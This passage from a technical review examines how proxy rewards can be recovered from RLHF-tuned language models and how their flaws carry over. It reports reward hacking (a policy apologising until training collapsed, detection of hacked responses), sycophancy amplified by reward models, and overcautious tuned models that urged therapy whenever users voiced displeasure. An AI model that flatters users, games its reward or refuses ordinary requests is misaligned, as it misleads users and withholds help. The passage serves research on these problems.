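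Copying the policy well also doesn't require a separate reward network. The researchers applied DPO, treating the tuned model's responses as preferred to the reference model's. The resulting model reached an average reward of 4.52, a divergence of 0.018 and a win rate of 49.6%, all slightly better than retraining on the recovered reward. The advantage of a separate network is that researchers can examine it and apply it to new text.

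### A distribution over possible rewards

A single recovered reward comes with no indication of where it might be wrong. Bou and colleagues instead estimate how plausible many different rewards are, given the responses. They represent each response y as a list of numbers φ(y) from a fixed encoder, and its reward as the weighted sum θ·φ(y). Before looking at any responses, they assume that each weight in θ follows a normal distribution centred on zero. For a response y₊ from the tuned model and y₋ from the base model, they take the probability of preferring y₊ to be

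σ( α θ·(φ(y₊) − φ(y₋)) )

where α is a fixed constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting distribution by this probability for every pair, which favours weights that rank the tuned model's responses higher. The result is the posterior distribution. Since nobody can calculate it exactly, the researchers approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

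The researchers split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. They tracked the posterior's width with the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds. This drop is spread over many weights because the model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by only about 16%. Accuracy on pairs was 0.760 for the single-round fit and 0.752 after five rounds.

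With exact Bayesian calculation, processing the same pairs in five rounds or all at once gives the same posterior. Any extra narrowing of the posterior therefore comes from using more pairs or from the approximation, not from the sequence.

On the toxicity task, the recovered reward preferred the tuned model's response in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. One shouldn't expect 100%, because in many pairs neither response was toxic. Before tuning, the models in the study wrote toxic continuations for only about 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts. For the same reason, the 75% and 77% aren't directly comparable with the 84% to 88% that Beigi and colleagues obtained by checking pairs against the original reward model.

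The researchers then repeated the procedure with a reward model for helpfulness. Accuracy was 0.725 for the smaller model and 0.729 for the larger one. In judging individual texts for toxicity, the larger model raised the chance that a non-toxic text scored above a toxic one from 0.83 to 0.92. The corresponding figure for helpfulness stayed at 0.70, likely because this reward function takes only the response as input. Whether an answer is helpful depends on the question, while abuse is often recognisable without the prompt.

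The researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tested how well three measures distinguished the affected responses from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average recovered reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the recovered reward's variance under the posterior scored 0.86 to 0.88. An auditor could therefore use high variance to flag responses on which the recovered reward is unreliable.

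When Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the reward from the first round, the model began answering with fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words but had no relation to the prompt. Training was unstable, and the final toxicity was higher than with the later rewards. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did, and the responses stayed fluent. A reward can therefore distinguish ordinary responses fairly well and still be a bad training target, because training leads the model to responses that the data used to fit the reward did not cover.

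### When the measures disagree

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a further study from largely the same group, shows how much the choice of measure can affect how close a recovered reward appears to the original. The study gave extra weight to pairs that the fitted reward put in the wrong order or scored almost equally. It compared the resulting rewards with the original toxicity classifier using STARC, a distance that removes differences in average level and overall scale, then adds up the differences that remain. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in level and scale, and 2 for exact opposites.

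On Pythia-410M, a standard method classified responses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.760 and had a distance of 0.709 from the original reward. The version with extra weight on failures raised the F1 score to 0.802, the best in the study, but also increased the distance to 0.822. Patel and colleagues write that this kind of fit had the smallest distance, but in their table the smallest distance, 0.628, belongs to a version that used toxicity labels to identify the failures.

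Classification depends only on which side of a threshold a score falls, while STARC compares the relative sizes of scores across the whole range. Forcing near-ties apart could easily improve classification but distort those relative sizes. The better classifier may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model avoids toxic text, but one who wants to know how much the proxy reward penalised mild rudeness compared with threats needs the relative sizes.

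In a retraining test on another small model, SmolLM2-360M, the failure-weighted reward reduced toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the original reward. This is a practical improvement, but it does not show which recovered reward is closer to the original. Two rewards that differ only on responses the policy never produces will train the same policy, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point with either reward. Retraining is more useful for detecting a bad reward, as with the fragments from Llama, than for proving that a good one matches the original.

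### Recovery of the proxy, by design

In all these studies, the reward described as "ground truth" or "true" is a proxy. For Joselowitz and colleagues, Patel and colleagues and the main experiments of Bou and colleagues, it is a toxicity classifier. For Beigi and colleagues it is a reward model, and for Marks and colleagues a word list or a preference dataset. Using a proxy is sensible because testing a recovery method requires something definite to compare the result with, though Bou and colleagues list the use of a classifier as ground truth among their limitations. A perfect score on any of these tests would therefore mean a perfect copy of the proxy reward, including its mistakes. GPT-4's verdicts on the retrained policies do not change this, since a tie only means that the new policy is about as good as the old one.

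One comment from the tests by Joselowitz and colleagues shows how recovering the proxy reward differs from recovering the designers' intent. The comment told someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ended with an insult. Most readers would call it toxic, but the original classifier scored it 1.28, on the non-toxic side of zero. The reward recovered from the 70M model scored it 1.37, and the one recovered from the 410M model scored it −8.74. The 70M reward therefore reproduced the classifier's verdict on this comment, while the 410M reward did not. The 410M reward also rated the same request as toxic without the insult, at −2.27, so this case is not evidence that it judges toxicity better.

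The same study contains an apparent exception to the rule that a recovered reward can at best equal the proxy. Judged by people's labels, the recovered 410M reward was about one percentage point more accurate than the original classifier. The two disagreed on 28.0% of the test comments. Because both give yes-or-no answers, exactly one was right each time they disagreed. The recovered reward was right in disagreements covering 14.6% of the test comments, and the classifier in those covering the other 13.4%. The difference might suggest that the tuned model had learned something about toxicity that its training reward lacked.

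The errors suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the recovered reward was much stricter than the original classifier. It caught 95% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 26% of the others, while the published figures imply that the original classifier caught about 69% and wrongly flagged about 2%. The drop in missed toxic comments happened to offset the rise in false alarms. Moving the original classifier's threshold would also have traded missed toxic comments for false alarms. The strictness may not come from the tuned model, because the researchers used zero as the boundary, and a fit to differences between scores does not determine where zero lies.

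Toxicity labels may also have entered the fitting. Joselowitz and colleagues describe the pairs as model outputs in their method section, but their account of the experiments describes a pool of 1,500 labelled Jigsaw comments. If the fit had simply learned from labelled comments, it should have worked for the control models too, and it did not. Even so, pairing non-toxic responses with toxic ones requires first judging which are which. The researchers also ran the fit many times and reported the rewards that were most accurate on labelled comments. Identical runs differ by tens of percentage points, so choosing the best one could easily account for a one-point lead over the original classifier.

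## Flaws in the proxy reward that reappear in the recovered one

The most important mistakes that a recovered reward can copy from the proxy reward are systematic ones, such as a few extra points for length, agreement or an apology across many prompts. Training makes the policy more likely to produce responses that earn these points, so a reward computed from the policy includes them too.

### How a residue forms

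A residue is a habit left in the policy because the proxy reward favoured it. It often starts as a correlation. Suppose raters prefer informative answers, and informative answers tend to be longer. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, and it can predict many of them from length alone, which is far easier to detect than informativeness. It therefore learns to give length a positive weight, even if no rater cared about length.

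*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to illustrate two versions of this error. Longer answers may have been more informative without length itself improving them, so rewarding length produces longer answers of the same quality. Or added length may have improved answers within the range the reward model learned from but not beyond it, where the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher. The researchers had seen tuned models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Wang and colleagues call traits like length "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many criteria into one number. It is usually easier for a policy to increase these traits than to improve the substance of its answers.

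*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) follows one such trait through the whole chain: sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Suppose a user states a false belief, the reference model agrees with it 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.72, and agrees 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 148, and the policy agrees 97% of the time.

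Inverting either policy recovers the same bonus for agreeing. In both cases, the log-ratio of an agreeing response, multiplied by that policy's β, exceeds that of a correcting response by exactly 0.5. How often the policy agrees depends on how hard the developer trains it, but the recovered bonus depends only on the reward model.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Let g be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it does not. In the notation used so far, training changes the trait's frequency by

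E[g under π\*] − E[g under π₀] = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where the covariance is over responses from the reference model. The trait becomes more common if it occurs disproportionately among high-reward responses. The exponential gives most weight to the very highest scores, so under a weak penalty a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can increase sycophancy even if agreement scores lower on average. The change also depends on the starting point. If the reference model almost never accepts a particular falsehood, moderate training has little to amplify.

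The reward gap can come only from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. With unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average reward exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing them are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

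To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses made the final answer sycophantic more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that whether the reward favours agreement predicts whether optimising for it makes the policy more sycophantic. The experiment did not examine the data behind these reward models, so the link back to raters rests on the proof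 and on earlier findings that people prefer responses matching the user's beliefs.

A reward recovered from a policy trained this way should therefore favour agreement on about a third of such prompts and correction on the rest. An investigator who averaged over all the prompts might see an overall preference for correction and miss the problem.

Training can also leave a model too cautious. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes tuned models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. That advice is right for some users, but training had extended it too far. Training had pushed the policy's harmlessness scores into the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal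 range. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

### Where the intended goal stops improving

Measuring overoptimisation requires scoring responses on the intended goal as well as on the proxy, and paying people for thousands of such scores is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

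They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the model. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let a and b be positive constants fitted to the data (α and β in the original paper). The second column below gives the formulas that fitted the gain in gold score. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the other columns.

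| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | exp(a/b − 1) | b·exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

If the best-of-n curve holds that far, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is e², or about 7.4. These ratios do not show which method is safer, because the constants differ between the methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve a given improvement. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak.

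The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They trusted the reinforcement learning formula less near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers attribute the downturn in gold score, and so most of b, to responses unlike any that the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In this setup, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early, because it limited how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result could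 depend on their training settings.

DPO and related methods train no separate reward model, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts on the responses replaced the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

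In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional preference data helps. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

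The reason is easiest to see in their simplified model, where the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m such draws improves only very slowly as m grows, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. If σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K the permitted KL divergence and p the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt, no method can gain more than

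σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Once K exceeds the second term, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy.

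That reweighting follows the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Lowering β therefore moves the policy past the peak in gold score. But inverting it at any β, with the reference model's probabilities, returns the same proxy scores. The recovered reward is thus identical on both sides of the peak, and an investigator can't tell from it whether the developer stopped in time. (The main reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty, so the formula would not invert those policies exactly.)

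Both studies also leave out flaws in the raters' own judgements. The gold model replaces the raters, so the curves show only how far the proxy departs from those judgements. Gao and colleagues name the gap between the raters' judgements and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work. If raters like flattery, the gold score will rise with the proxy score as the policy becomes more flattering, and no downturn will appear.

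### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the history of one such flaw in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

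The creatures became conspicuous in GPT-5.4's responses. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins". OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

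The instructions explained some of this, but they did not mention goblins. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the bonus or explain how the reward came to have it.

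This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, creature words also became more frequent without those instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy setting to the others. It did not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for transfer is the audit and the parallel rise, both of which fit that explanation well.

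A tic can also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made common can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that, as quoted by Mother Jones, tells the model not to mention these creatures, or any other animals, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

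### Inverting the goblin model

Nobody has published a recovered reward for these models, so what follows is an inference from OpenAI's account. Treat "contains a creature word" as a single yes-or-no feature of a response. Let q be the share of responses with that feature before reinforcement learning, and let training multiply the share by k. The recovered bonus for a creature word is then

β · [ log k − log( (1 − kq) / (1 − q) ) ]

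For a rare word, the second logarithm is close to zero, so the bonus is about β · log k. It depends on the proportional increase and barely on how common the word was.

OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose training tripled the share of responses with creature words, from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy instructions and from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. The recovered bonus is then 1.12β with the instructions and 1.10β without.

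With the Nerdy instructions, inversion would correctly show that the reward favoured creature words, though it might get the size of the bonus wrong. Without them, it would recover almost the same bonus, even though the Nerdy reward was never applied to those responses. An investigator who tested only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had rewarded mentions of goblins in ordinary conversation. Testing both settings would not correct the mistake, because a preference that holds with and without the instructions looks more like a general value than a side effect of one optional style.

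The choice of measure also matters. With the same invented rates, the mixture-weighted score that Christian and colleagues used to give less weight to rare tokens is 0.022 under the Nerdy instructions and 0.00022 without them. In ordinary conversation, the habit would probably be lost among thousands of other small differences, even though users were noticing it.

For GPT-5.5, the recovered reward would also depend on the reference model. Suppose the fine-tuning examples had already taught the model to mention goblins before reinforcement learning began. If the investigator used that fine-tuned model as the reference, both it and the final policy would mention goblins, and much of the tendency would cancel out of the log-ratio. If the investigator used the model from before any fine-tuning, the recovered reward would favor mentioning goblins.

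### Preferences that come with the base model

Goblins came from a reward that somebody designed to encourage playfulness, but other flaws come from the language model on which the developer built the reward model, rather than from the designers or the raters.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever. The researchers grouped the words using psychologists' list of agency words, which concern achieving individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

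The difference was moderate, but it extended to the highest-ranked tokens, which matter most for training. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based one, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Public reward models differ in training data as well as base model, so the researchers trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. The original language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained, showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words. This is strong evidence that the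 difference comes from the base model, since the raters' choices were identical.

Training on more preference data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, though it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close that gap. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large difference, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

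Comparing the policy with its reference model does not remove the biases that the reward model inherited from its own base model. The log-ratio subtracts the tendencies the policy started with, but the reward model's biases entered through the scores used to train the policy. Suppose a developer tunes a Gemma model using a Llama-based reward model that favours agency. The recovered reward should then favour agency too, which would accurately describe the proxy reward. But an investigator might conclude that the raters valued freedom over love, when the same raters' choices would have produced a different ranking with a Gemma-based reward model.

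### Apologies until training collapsed

An accidental bonus can also make training collapse. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy earned inflated rewards by apologising, which kept reinforcing the pattern until training collapsed.

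The researchers present this as an illustration, without measurements or an explanation of how the apology bonus arose. Raters may have preferred answers that admitted a mistake, and the reward model may have learned to score the word "sorry" highly instead of the admission. Whatever the cause, a reward recovered from this policy shortly before the collapse would probably rank apologies near the top, accurately reproducing the flaw in the proxy reward that ruined the model.

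### Why a residue looks like any other feature

In the four-response example, the recovered reward did not separate the intended credit for correctness from the accidental bonus for length. The same holds for any proxy reward, because training depends only on the total score. If one developer rewards goblins on purpose and another does so by accident, but their total scores are the same function, both will train the same policy from the same reference model. Any reward computed from that policy will therefore be the same for both.

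Size, consistency across prompts and strangeness don't reliably distinguish residues from intended parts of the reward. An accidental bonus can be larger than an intended one, as the apology case suggests. The goblin habit spread to prompts where nobody had rewarded it, while a preference for agreement can reverse from one prompt to the next. A sensible level of caution should also change with the prompt, so inconsistency doesn't by itself indicate a flaw. Goblins are strange enough for an investigator to notice, but a preference for words such as "freedom" or "success" doesn't look strange, and neither does polite agreement.

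There is better evidence that responses produced by reward hacking look different inside a network. Huang and colleagues ran a small comparison of the policy's hidden states, using eight hacked and eight normal responses to each prompt. Average similarity was 0.67 among the hacked responses, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two kinds. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 15 datasets. In the internal representation of a specially designed reward model, hacked responses were consistently far from the responses of the model before reinforcement learning, while normal responses from the tuned model stayed close. The researchers used this distance to build a statistical test for hacking.

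A developer can use such tests to decide when to stop training, but they measure how unusual a response is, not whether anyone wanted it. They might miss a mild effect of a flawed reward, such as one extra paragraph per answer, and could flag a large change that the designers wanted. Miao and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to decide which responses counted as hacked before they could show that those responses were outliers. Beigi and colleagues likewise need an outside judgement when they look for "hacking features" inside a recovered reward.

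When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for other creatures, it classed "pigeon" as a tic but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A recovered reward could give both words the same bonus, and an investigator would still have to check whether the user had asked about frogs.

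## Where the recovered reward differs from the proxy reward

A recovered reward can also differ from the proxy reward. Sometimes several reward functions produce the same policy, so an investigator can't tell them apart with any amount of data about the policy. In other cases, real training or the investigator's choices don't meet the conditions under which the recovery formula is exact. Either problem would bring the recovered reward closer to the intended goal only by luck.

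### Which rewards fit the same policy

A reward function is identifiable if no other reward function fits the available evidence equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) determine how far several kinds of evidence identify the reward function, assuming an unlimited supply of each. In their setup, an agent takes an action a in a state s, arrives in a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

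One change to the reward never affects which policy is best. Give every state a number Φ(s), with zero for states in which the task is over, and replace the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. The agent gains a bonus when it enters a state with a high Φ and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole sequence of states, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

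An optimal policy, which takes only the best actions, leaves much more of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that any reward fits such a policy if it makes the same actions best in every state. In the four-response example, a policy trained to the optimum without a KL penalty would write only the long correct response. The proxy reward, which gives 1 for correctness and 0.5 for length, fits that policy, but so does a reward that gives 0.01 for correctness and 100 for length. The second reward would rank a long wrong answer far above a short correct one.

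A Boltzmann-rational policy reveals more about the reward because its probabilities depend on the sizes of the differences between actions' expected total rewards, as well as their order. It gives every action some probability, which falls exponentially as the action's expected total reward falls further below that of the best one. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. The same holds for a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). KL-penalised training does this if the reference model gives all responses equal probability, and any other known reference model only adds a known term to the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts that the economists Magnac and Thesmar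 proved a version of this result in 2002 for models of how people make choices over time.

Patel and colleagues treat recovery for language models as a one-step problem. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the task then ends. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, because Φ is zero at the end, potential shaping only subtracts Φ(x), a constant for each prompt. The unknown β · log Z in the recovery formula is a constant of this kind. S′-redistribution cannot change the reward, because each response leads to only one outcome. The reward's overall scale is also undetermined unless the investigator knows β.

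*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes another setup, in which each token is an action and the reward comes with the last token. The states are unfinished responses, and each can have its own value of Φ. If later rewards are not discounted, moving reward from the end of a refusal to its opening "Sorry" leaves the policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from the policy which tokens were rewarded.

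### Using the reward for something else

These ambiguities are harmless as long as the investigator uses the recovered reward for the task it came from. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a positive change of scale. A reward recovered perfectly from a Boltzmann-rational policy therefore ranks every policy for that task correctly.

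The scale matters when someone retrains a model with a fixed penalty or adds the recovered reward to another score. If the recovered reward in the four-response example were twice the size of the proxy, retraining with β still at 0.5 would raise the share of long responses to 88% instead of 73%.

The constant for each prompt matters when someone compares answers to different prompts. A company that blocked every response scoring below a fixed threshold might block all answers to one question and none to another. The constant can also change what a model learns if the model can influence the next prompt. Suppose the recovered reward adds ten points to every answer about cooking and none to answers about tax. This would have no effect on training with single responses, because the model does not choose the question. But if the model were trained on whole conversations, it could get more reward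 by steering users towards cooking.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the way actions lead to new states changes at all, some of the rewards that fit the original policy are as far apart as possible on the researchers' distance measure. The same is true if the discount factor changes, in any task where actions affect what happens next. The first result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the state that follows an action, so it is weaker for simpler reward functions.

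All these theorems assume unlimited data. With limited data, even more rewards fit, which may partly explain why Joselowitz and colleagues recovered such different rewards from repeated runs. Bou and colleagues try to measure this ambiguity with their posterior.

### Responses that training never sampled

Shang and colleagues proved for a simple case that a policy may contain very little information about the rewards of responses that the starting model almost never wrote. Sampling adds to the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning scores only a limited number of responses to each prompt, drawn from the current policy. If the policy writes a certain response once in a million attempts and training samples 100,000 responses to that prompt, there is about a 90% chance that training never scores it. In that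 case, the response still has a log-ratio, but the log-ratio's value comes from the side effects of training on other responses.

The investigator's sample can also leave gaps in coverage. For example, the reward network of Beigi and colleagues has to extrapolate to any text that neither the tuned nor the reference model generated.

The choice of responses can also change how important a feature appears. Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward relies on features such as length by finding the weights that best predict its scores, and these weights depend on the responses used. For example, if a reward gives extra points for length only up to 300 words, an investigator would find a strong length bonus when testing it on short answers but none when testing it on long essays.

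### Training that stops early or runs in stages

The recovery formula assumes that training reached the best possible policy, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for this training, as an approximate way to optimise the penalised objective.

Stopping training early does little harm if every response's log-ratio has moved the same fraction of the way to its final value. If every log-ratio were 60% of its final size, the recovered reward differences would all be 60% of their true size and in the correct order. Skalse and Abate prove that for policies trained with an entropy bonus, assuming the wrong strength for that bonus only rescales the recovered reward. No other mismatch between the assumed and actual training is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies.

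Gradient training generally does not move responses evenly. Take a simple policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, where a higher score means a higher probability. If r̄ is the average reward under the reference model, the first exact training step changes each score in proportion to π₀(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ ). Rare responses therefore move slowly, as in this invented example:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Relative change in score |
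|---|---|---|---|
| Common and good | 0.60 | 1 | +0.228 |
| Rare and best | 0.01 | 2 | +0.014 |
| Common and bad | 0.39 | 0 | −0.242 |

An investigator who inverted the policy after this step would rank the common good response above the rare best one, even though the rare one's proxy reward is twice as high. Training to the optimum would correct the order.

Developers also often train a model in stages. Suppose one stage uses reward r₁ with penalty strength β₁, and the next starts from the resulting model and uses r₂ with β₂. If both stages reach their optimum, comparing the final policy π₂ with the original model π₀ gives

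log( π₂(y) / π₀(y) ) = r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ + a constant for the prompt

If r₁ measures helpfulness with β₁ at 0.1 and r₂ measures safety with β₂ at 0.5, a point of safety counts for a fifth as much as a point of helpfulness in the combined score that the investigator recovers. The developer never used this score, and the investigator cannot separate it into its parts without the intermediate model from between the two stages. A supervised stage would add another term that doesn't correspond to any score. Even within one stage, a reward meant for one setting can affect behavior in another, as happened with the goblins.

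### When an error looks like an improvement

An investigator who compares the policy with the wrong reference model adds an error to the recovered reward. The error equals β times the logarithm of the right reference probability divided by the wrong one, so it grows with β. A strong penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a mismatch between reference models can easily outweigh the effect of the reward.

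In the four-response example, using the wrong reference model made the length bonus look too large. The same error can also make a recovered reward look better than the proxy. Suppose the earlier version of the model had instead given probability 0.4 to each long response and 0.1 to each short one, before intermediate training brought all four to 0.25. The recovered length bonus is then 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the credit for correctness is still exactly 1. This is closer to the intended reward than the proxy was, so someone might conclude that the model had learned to value substance over padding. But the model still writes long responses 73% of the time, and the bonus is negative only because the earlier version wrote them 80% of the time.

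Correcting a known flaw in the proxy reward doesn't guarantee a better model either. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a public reward model, subtracting a penalty from its score for each token in the response. The responses became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

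### Rewards that depend on particular words

The log-ratio's weakness with unfamiliar wording can be severe. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and co-authors trained implicit reward models, which use the log-ratio, and explicit ones, which use hidden representations. Both kinds had the same starting language models, preference data and training objective.

In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so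 training had led the implicit models to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

The researchers also trained both kinds on real preference data, using six language models with up to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
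| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

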